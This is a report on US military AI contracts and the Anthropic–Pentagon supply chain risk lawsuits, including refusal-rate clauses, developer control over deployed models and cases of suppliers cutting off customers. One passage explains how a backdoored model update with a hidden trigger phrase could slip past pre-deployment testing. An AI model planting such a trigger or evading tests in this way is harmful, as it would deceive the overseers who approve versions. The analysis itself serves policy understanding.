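Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's. It would be true even if OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and the 27 February version had replaced it. Evans's statement would then be false, because he said that OpenAI had never agreed to such language. The signed page is evidence against Evans, but it might refer to a later text of P00003 without the clause. The 27 February version has the same heading on Mission Models and could help settle the matter, but the government redacted everything under that heading. On the present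 evidence, the Department clearly wanted a model that seldom refused, but outsiders cannot establish whether OpenAI ever agreed to provide one.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". It may have meant a smaller reduction than that, because a model with few trained refusals can still run behind strict classifiers, and some reduction is necessary for the inspector to get an answer. The phrase's main fault is that it covers only one kind of error, refusing too much, so a model that answered everything would satisfy it. A better clause would set two targets on an agreed list of test questions. To use illustrative figures, the model could be required to refuse at most 5 of 1,000 permitted requests and block at least 990 of 1,000 forbidden ones. The two sides would then have to write down which requests are forbidden.

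### Google, xAI and Claude Gov

Google's reported terms give it less control than OpenAI claims to have. The Information, a technology news site, reported the deal in April 2026, citing a person familiar with it, and The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and it has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Both sides agree that the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the condition about human oversight might even allow mass surveillance if a person supervised it.

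Reuters could not verify the report. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a matching account on X, and Fortune (2026) quotes him describing the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but he was also criticising his own employer in public, which lends the report some support. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the "all lawful use" standard through its own source. If Google makes the adjustments itself, its staff will at least know that the filters have changed, even if they never learn what the Department does next.

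Less is public about xAI. A Defense Department official told Axios that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, and it accepted the "all lawful use" standard (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026).

OpenAI's contrast between itself and less careful rivals also needs some qualification. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published two weeks before the February deal, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their guardrails for ordinary users in their unclassified Pentagon work. This may not contradict OpenAI's promise, since a company can replace its public guardrails with others written for officials. But an agency's version of ChatGPT probably refuses fewer requests than the public one.

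Anthropic also reduced refusals in Claude Gov, which it said had passed the same safety testing as its other models. To limit misuse, it relied on its usage policy. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that this policy had always reflected the company's view that certain uses were off limits. Anthropic insisted on firmer written limits than the other companies, but it had little technical means of enforcing them because it could not see the Department's prompts.

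| Company | Uses the terms allow | Who controls the safety settings | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes; no deliberate surveillance of Americans; weapons limits follow existing rules | OpenAI | OpenAI's published extracts and a partly redacted contract |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose; two uses "should not" happen without human oversight | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request | An unnamed source, with partial support from Axios and Turner |
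| xAI | All lawful uses | Not public | Axios |
| Anthropic, before the Department dropped it | Its usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trained the model but could not block requests after delivery | Court records |

### Who should set the limits

Developers know better than their customers how their models fail. An officer who reads a fluent, ranked list of targets cannot tell how often such lists are wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that fully autonomous weapons need proper guardrails, "which don't exist today", according to Security Management. The Department replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a written ban would have restricted it little, although its officials may have objected to the precedent. Knowing how a product fails gives a company good reason to warn the buyer and to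 refuse to sell it for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the company is a good judge of military necessity.

The law also leaves gaps that companies can fill. Congress has not restricted the use of AI on purchased data, and in April 2026 Axios judged that Congress was far from passing any guardrails for military AI. Until it does, a supplier's conditions may be the only specific limits in force. These conditions are not very durable. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. Khlaaf wants strong safeguards but worries about companies making decisions in war "that are ultimately state obligations".

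The free-speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies argued in a court brief that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Even if they are right, this would protect a company from punishment for its choices, but it would not require an agency to buy the resulting model.

Supporters of agency control appeal mainly to democracy. Voters can replace a president but not the head of an AI company, and few people would want a software firm to approve each military operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards.

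The democratic argument would be stronger if elected representatives knew what the Department had agreed to. Senator Warren (2026) complained in a July 2026 letter to Hegseth that the Department had told Congress nothing of substance about its agreements with eight companies, except that they allow "lawful operational use". The government's interpretation of what is lawful can also be secret. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning on buying personal data, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. In such cases, the government's own lawyers decide for now what "all lawful purposes" covers.

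Reliability is the agency's better argument. Commanders plan around equipment whose limits they know, and a model that answers a question one day and refuses it the next could ruin an operation. In its case against Anthropic, the government described AI systems as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. But an agency can deal with most of this danger without taking over the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's reply that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. If the contract also bars changes to the model or its classifiers without notice, the inspector's team can learn in advance which questions the model won't answer and arrange another way to answer them.

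The Department has a simpler source of control in its policy of keeping several models. According to Vincent, Emil Michael's reason for the policy was that the leading model keeps changing. It also weakens every supplier's limits, because users may be able to take a request that ChatGPT refuses to Grok or Gemini. In that case, the most permissive company sets the limit for the whole Department.

For that reason, contracts are a poor way to settle the most serious questions. A law would apply to every model at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, which would guarantee the human operator at least that long to consider a decision. Five seconds is very little time, but Congress could debate the number in public. Developers would still rightly help decide what their models can do safely, as long as they state the limits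 before delivery and give warning before changing them.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can read the clauses that OpenAI chose to publish. When The Intercept (2026) asked in March for specific contract language, a company spokeswoman sent only links to Altman's public statements. Documents released since confirm that engineers may go to the commands and that an oversight section exists. They do not confirm that OpenAI has "full discretion" over the safety stack, or show who can read classifier alerts or change the settings.

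Spending records are little help, because HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's prototype agreement gives dates and sums but nothing on how the model should behave.

Independent researchers cannot test the models used in classified work either. They can measure how often the public ChatGPT refuses a request, but Anthropic limited Claude Gov to people working in classified environments, and researchers cannot reach the models on the Department's classified networks. Congress has more power to find out. Warren asked the Department for the full text of all eight agreements and for any differences between them. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms in May still matched those of 28 February, and how the Department compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models. An inspector general with cleared staff could go further by putting the same questions to the public and government versions of a model,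 and could then publish each version's refusal rate without revealing secrets.

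## The Anthropic court cases on changing or stopping a delivered model

Much of what outsiders know about a developer's power over a model the military already has comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on 9 March 2026. The Defense Department had just declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger government systems. One of the Department's reasons was that Anthropic might disable Claude or tamper with it during a war. Anthropic's executives replied in sworn statements that they had no way to do this. One federal court ruled for the company and another for the Department.

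### Two conditions and a deadline

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for military customers was already looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

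Dario Amodei defended the two conditions in emails to Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief. He argued that the surveillance condition was needed because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that the weapons condition was needed because Claude was not yet reliable enough. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

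Michael's main objection went beyond the written terms. In a later court statement, he said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to the two conditions, but only if the Department called the company in real time to ask. Michael took this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted such a role. If Michael remembered the offer correctly, it is the best support for the Department's position, because a company that grants exceptions case by case takes part in operational decisions.

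On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, and said he would otherwise either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the conditions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

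At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to make the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

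Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

The Department relied on two overlapping laws that define the danger differently and send disputes to different courts. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reported that the designation covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services.

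The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology more broadly, and it defines the risk as one that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it.

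A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The older law doesn't allow such a petition, so Anthropic challenged that designation before Judge Lin in San Francisco, together with the President's order and Hegseth's announcement.

On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked all three of the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that under the two rulings the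 Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts, defence contractors could use it only outside their Pentagon work, and other agencies could go on buying it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the April ruling and said the military needed "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems.

### The sworn claims about control

Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The table compares the two accounts and shows where things stood when Judge Lin ruled in August.

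| Issue | The government's claim | Anthropic's evidence | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access | Claude could contain "backdoors" | Staff cannot get into a deployed model or see the Department's prompts | The government offered no contrary evidence |
| Shutting Claude off | Anthropic could disable it during an operation | Anthropic has no technical means of shutting down a deployed model | The government stopped arguing the point |
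| Change over time | Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" | A deployed model is static and cannot change by itself | The government did not dispute this |
| Harmful updates | A new version could carry hidden faults or sabotage | Cloud hosts and the Department test each version before the Department approves it | The government's main remaining argument |

"Static" means that the weights stay as they were on delivery. Ordinary software gets small patches, often automatically, but Anthropic cannot patch Claude this way. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely.

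A static model can still give different answers to the same question, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. An integrator can change the answers further by changing the standing instructions. Michael's worry about "drift" would make sense if it referred to these changes, but the memo attributed drift to new data that Anthropic would introduce, and the declarations showed that the company had no way to introduce any.

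The government changed its argument within a week. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

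The evidence that Anthropic had no remote switch is strong but not independent. It comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's executives, who had an obvious interest in the answer, and no outside expert inspected the systems for the court. Judge Lin decided the case without a trial, and a judge doing so accepts sworn evidence that the other side does not contest. The declarations are convincing because the Department and its contractors could have contradicted them. They run the machines and know who has accounts on them, so they could have produced a log of any Anthropic login.

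The finding is also limited to models on the Department's national security systems. Anthropic can still close an account that uses Claude on the company's own servers.

### What Anthropic could still do

Even if the declarations are entirely true, Anthropic keeps some power over the military's use of Claude, because it decides whether there will be a next version and what goes into it.

A company can use the first power without bad faith. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its questions. Training choices made for the public had hampered a government laboratory's work without any remote access. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the record contains no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

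Deliberate sabotage is harder to rule out than Anthropic's description of the testing might suggest. Testers give a new version prompts that imitate real military work, then compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. This is good at finding common faults but can miss rare ones. If a hypothetical version went badly wrong on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90), and a test of 30,000 prompts would have about a 5 per cent chance.

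A supplier could also hide a trigger in a model by training it to behave normally until it meets one particular phrase, much as Zhang and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiment. Even the larger test would be very unlikely to include that phrase by chance. The "poisoned" update the government feared is therefore technically possible. But any other developer could poison a model too, and the government produced no evidence that Anthropic intended to do so. The Department had also searched for malicious changes in the Claude software it already used, and did not claim to have found any.

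The Department did not contest that it controls when a new Claude model goes into service. It can therefore avoid a bad new version by keeping the old one, but the older model will fall behind its rivals.

The company's remaining power is to stop supplying. Declining to deliver another version is not sabotage, and suppliers are ordinarily free to leave when a contract ends. The military would still feel the loss, though more slowly than if the company had shut the model off. Hegseth seems to have had this in mind on 27 February, because the same announcement that called Anthropic a security risk also told it to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers saw this as a contradiction, but the government could fairly answer that, in wartime, an orderly withdrawal from a supplier it distrusts is safer than an abrupt one.

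### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She set aside the designation under the older law and found the President's order and Hegseth's announcement unlawful. She entered final judgment and set out the detailed remedies in a separate order, according to a summary by the lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026).

On control, she treated Anthropic's lack of access as settled. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so only distrust of the company set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

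She did not accept that distrust was enough. In her reading, the older law targets "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and stuck to them. A supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly. If it did, the limits Congress wrote into the law would have no effect, because a Secretary could distrust anyone.

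The timing also weakened the government's case. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael produced the justification the following Monday. No agency had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic in years of working with it. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was using the model. Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and that this was retaliation forbidden by the First Amendment. She cited Michael's memo, which described the risk as having "escalated" partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

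She found procedural faults as well:

- Anthropic had no notice of the accusation and no chance to answer it before the penalties took effect.
- The law requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. The six letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation.
- The Department's own rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

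The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that he could not have meant it literally.

Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed one of its claims against five agencies that had not taken a final decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, criticised her ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Her ruling answers part of this criticism, because it left the Department free to stop buying Claude. The uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason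 to find that the supplier might commit sabotage, a label that damages its reputation.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The opinion records that, in the contract dispute, the Department excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions.

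The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the Secretary's job. Bot Mutiny, a news blog, reports in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that the majority found ample support for the Department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a kind of risk the law covers.

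The oral argument on 19 May helps explain why Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not protect it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao suggested two sufficient grounds for seeing a potential risk: the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier. Proof that nobody at Anthropic can log in addresses neither ground. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

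These models are unpredictable, and the Department is entitled to worry about that. But unpredictability isn't a reason to exclude only one company, because the models that have replaced Claude on classified networks are black boxes as well. The case for treating Anthropic differently from its rivals must therefore rest on distrust of the company, as Judge Lin said. The two courts disagreed about whether distrust is a permissible reason.

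The majority also accepted the speed of the decision. An agency using the 2018 law must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but the law allows the agency to act first when there is an urgent national security need. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes the ruling as upholding an immediate exclusion on those grounds. Anthropic was able to object afterwards. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Department reconsidered and confirmed its decision at the start of June.

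Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She probably argued that Anthropic did not fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that it did, but the summary has probably left out a "not". That position would agree with the majority on the central issue, and she had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at oral argument in May.

### Why the two courts could differ

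The wording of the laws is part of the answer. The law Judge Lin applied required "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and she read those words as requiring hostile, hidden conduct. The law the D.C. Circuit applied required only "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. In ordinary use, "manipulate" can simply mean control or adjust, so a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests could be said to manipulate the product openly and without malice.

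The 2018 law lists manipulation after sabotage and malicious tampering, which supports a narrower reading, because courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The broad reading would also put other companies at risk. OpenAI, for instance, says that it controls the filters on its classified service, and a future Secretary who fell out with the company could call that control a supply chain risk.

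The courts also considered different decisions. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order cutting Anthropic off from every military contractor. The government could not tie either one to a specific danger. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Department's own purchases. Judges defer much more readily to a buyer choosing what goes into its own systems.

Despite these differences, the rulings partly conflict. Both cases arose from the same dispute, and both courts considered constitutional questions, but Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation. Her decision did not bind the appeals court, and its decision does not bind her because California is in a different federal circuit.

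In practice, the two rulings leave Anthropic in about the same position as in April. The Department may exclude Claude from its own purchases and has moved most of its classified AI work elsewhere. Civilian agencies may use Claude.

### The rehearing petition and the appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before the same three judges or the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny quotes the company's argument that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also objects to the lack of notice and argues that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and with Judge Lin's decision.

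Anthropic's complaint about notice may be its most promising. On 18 August, in a case about the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit itself held that the government must normally warn a company before labelling it a military threat, or show a particular need for urgency. Judge Lin relied on that decision. The government will probably answer that the 2018 law has its own provision for urgent cases and that the United States was at war.

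Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, has backed the petition, along with former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not ruled when Morse wrote about it on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it does, because Morse leaves out the petitions that failed. Even if the court agreed to rehear the case, the designation would remain in force until the judges decided otherwise.

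In the California case, the government appealed Judge Lin's temporary order on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for a D.C. Circuit ruling. The government could separately appeal Judge Lin's final judgment of 27 August. The deadline is normally 60 days, which would have been 26 October. If the government did not appeal by then, her judgment would stand whatever the D.C. Circuit decides about the other designation.

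## Cutting off a government customer and replacing a supplier

According to the court record, nobody at Anthropic could switch off the Claude models on the Defense Department's classified networks. Few suppliers have so little control over a model they have supplied. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it in minutes, and even a customer on a disconnected network needs someone's help with licences, repairs and new versions. Customers can also switch suppliers, and the Department took about seven months to replace Claude.

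### Five ways to end a service

The table runs from the fastest method to the slowest. The speeds are typical, and a contract can change them.

| Method | Who can do it | How quickly it takes effect | Which arrangements it affects | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling an account | Anyone with administrator rights over the service | Seconds to minutes | The developer's own servers and government cloud regions; in a disconnected region, only someone on site can do it | Switch to another supplier, restore its own copies of the data, go to court |
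| Letting a licence or certificate expire | Whoever issues the renewal | No effect until the end date, then immediate | Any, including government hardware if the software checks a licence | Renew early, issue its own certificates, negotiate a licence without an end date |
| Order from the supplier's own government | That government, acting through the supplier | Hours to weeks | Anything the supplier runs, repairs or updates | Apply for an exemption, or use a local operator |
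| Withdrawing staff | Supplier or integrator; also a government that revokes clearances | Weeks, or whenever the next serious fault occurs | Mainly classified regions and local installations | Train its own staff, or hire the people who are leaving |
| Stopping updates | Developer | Months | All | Keep the old version while it looks for a new supplier |

Each time an officer sends a question, the service checks that the officer's account and the agency's subscription are active. If an administrator deactivates either one, every later request fails. The agency's files may still be on the supplier's servers, but its staff cannot open them. Anthropic has cut off commercial customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

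A certificate is a digital identity document with an end date, and computers check it before they exchange data. If nobody renews it, connections fail when it expires. In December 2018 an expired certificate in software from Ericsson, the Swedish network supplier, left tens of millions of people in Britain without mobile data for most of a day. That was an accident, but a supplier could cause the same failure by refusing a renewal. Since March 2026 new certificates for public websites have lasted at most 200 days, so a service that relies on them cannot run for much more than six months without outside cooperation. Disconnected military networks can avoid this by issuing their own certificates. Software licences are harder to work around, because only the software's owner can extend them.

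A supplier's government can force it to cut off a customer against its wishes. In March 2025, during a quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts on an American portal for commercial satellite images. Maxar, the American company that took many of the images, confirmed the suspension and said that its other customer programmes had not changed. Some orders leave time to react. In October 2019 Adobe gave its Venezuelan customers three weeks' warning that it would close their accounts to comply with US sanctions, then kept them open after it obtained a licence from the US government. European governments worry most about this kind of cut-off, especially since the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

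After a supplier's engineers leave, an agency may notice little until a fault occurs that its own staff can't repair. Cleared replacements may take months to find. Operators of F-35 fighters face the same problem because the aircraft rely on their manufacturer's support. A government can also cause the problem itself by revoking a company's clearance, which removes all of the company's staff from classified work at once.

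When a customer has its own copy of the weights, as Los Alamos does, a company can usually cut it off only by stopping updates. This works slowly, as rival models improve and flaws in the surrounding software go unfixed.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft used the fastest method against part of a military customer in September 2025. On 6 August, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham had reported in the Guardian that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The investigation was joint with +972 Magazine and Local Call. Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit on security for its part of the cloud.

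In May 2025 the company announced that a review of its Israeli military work had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It conceded, however, that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy to conduct a second review.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the method in a note to staff on 25 September. The reviewers read Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, and staff emails and messages, but did not open the customer's content. A cloud company has to know how much storage each subscription uses, in which country, and which services to bill for. Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI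 services.

Billing records do not show what a file contains, so Microsoft depended on the journalists' sources for that. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Billing records also help detect only large-scale use. Thousands of terabytes of audio stand out on an invoice, but a few hundred requests to summarise a list of suspects would not. A developer whose model runs in someone else's classified region would not have the billing records.

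Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services, saying its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its other business with Israel continued, and Smith said specifically that its cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region was unaffected.

The cut-off came seven weeks after the first report. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of that report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. An unnamed Israeli security official said that Microsoft's decision would do the military no operational damage. Microsoft therefore enforced its terms without ending the surveillance. Locking the unit out on 6 August would have had far more effect, but the company would have been acting against a government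 based on a newspaper report it had not yet checked.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The facts are less settled about Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Users connect through small dishes called terminals, and SpaceX controls where the terminals work. Ukraine's army came to depend on them for communications and drones soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Accounts of what SpaceX did that autumn often confuse two episodes, one off Crimea and one near Kherson.

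In the biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He wrote that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have been complicit in "a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected himself, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly thought that coverage reached Crimea. Musk later added that US sanctions had barred the service there. On the corrected account, SpaceX refused to extend its service rather than cutting it off, though the drones were still lost.

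Reuters reported a more serious allegation in July 2025. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Ukrainian sources described a communications blackout in which surveillance drones lost contact and artillery struggled to aim, and a plan to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not explain which parts were wrong.

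The Kherson account is probably right that the service failed, because the Financial Times reported outages at the front in October 2022, well before anyone had a book or a reputation at stake in the story. The reason is less certain. The three anonymous sources describe a deliberate order, but no document has confirmed this. SpaceX had to redraw its coverage as the front moved, partly to keep Russian troops from using captured terminals, and coverage that lagged behind a fast advance would also have left Ukrainians disconnected.

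In a third interruption, about 1,300 of the Ukrainian military's terminals went offline in late October 2022 because of a funding gap, CNN reported. Donors, governments and volunteers had paid for Ukraine's terminals piecemeal, so no single contract obliged SpaceX to keep them all running or to give warning. In June 2023 the Defense Department confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave at least one government enforceable terms.

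SpaceX now owns xAI, whose Grok models run on the Pentagon's networks. Unlike Ukraine's army in 2022, the Pentagon has contracts with SpaceX, but the contract text covering Grok's classified use is not public.

### The Pentagon leaves Claude

In the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, both sides wanted a gradual exit. On 26 February 2026, the day before the deadline, Amodei promised that if the Department dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move to another provider and keep Claude available "for as long as required" on the terms already offered. Hegseth's announcement the next day gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

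After the formal notice of 4 March, the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. CBS News obtained an internal memo of 6 March in which the Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. The memo allowed exemptions where a critical mission had no workable alternative.

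The military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the President's order, according to a CBS News report cited in Ticong (2026), *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Amodei said his priority was that troops should not lose important tools during major combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

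### Why the move took months

Claude was built into Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. Jeans and Stone (2026) of Reuters reported on 4 March that Maven used many prompts and workflows made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Such a workflow might fetch a set of reports, ask the model to extract every location in a fixed format, and pass the result to a map. Another model, given the same request, might return the locations in a slightly different layout that the map could not read. It might also refuse requests that Claude had answered, or miss things that Claude had caught. Engineers therefore have to rerun each workflow on old examples, rewrite the instructions and test again. The new model also needs authorisation for the network before the revised workflows can reach users.

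On 12 March, two weeks after the President's order, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably be integrated with other large language models" in future (Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026)). Later that month the Pentagon reportedly made Maven, which was still using Claude, a "program of record", a status that eases its adoption across the military (Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026)).

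In June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews, a Taiwanese site citing Breaking Defense, reported in July that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, ahead of the Department's deadline.

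On 10 September Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, said the migration was about 90 per cent complete and that he expected it to finish by the end of the month. He told Vincent and other reporters that Maven and the rest of the Palantir work had moved "months ago", which would date the Maven move to between mid-March and about July. He did not say whether the 90 per cent referred to systems, users or work, and those shares could differ a good deal. He also did not identify the systems still waiting to move.

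The latest account of the move comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. Asked about Anthropic's models on CBS on 11 October, he replied, "It's already been replaced," and said there had been no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Google and xAI as the new suppliers, alongside open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. Application developers choose among them. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sankar said Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he has no regrets.

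### What one model cost

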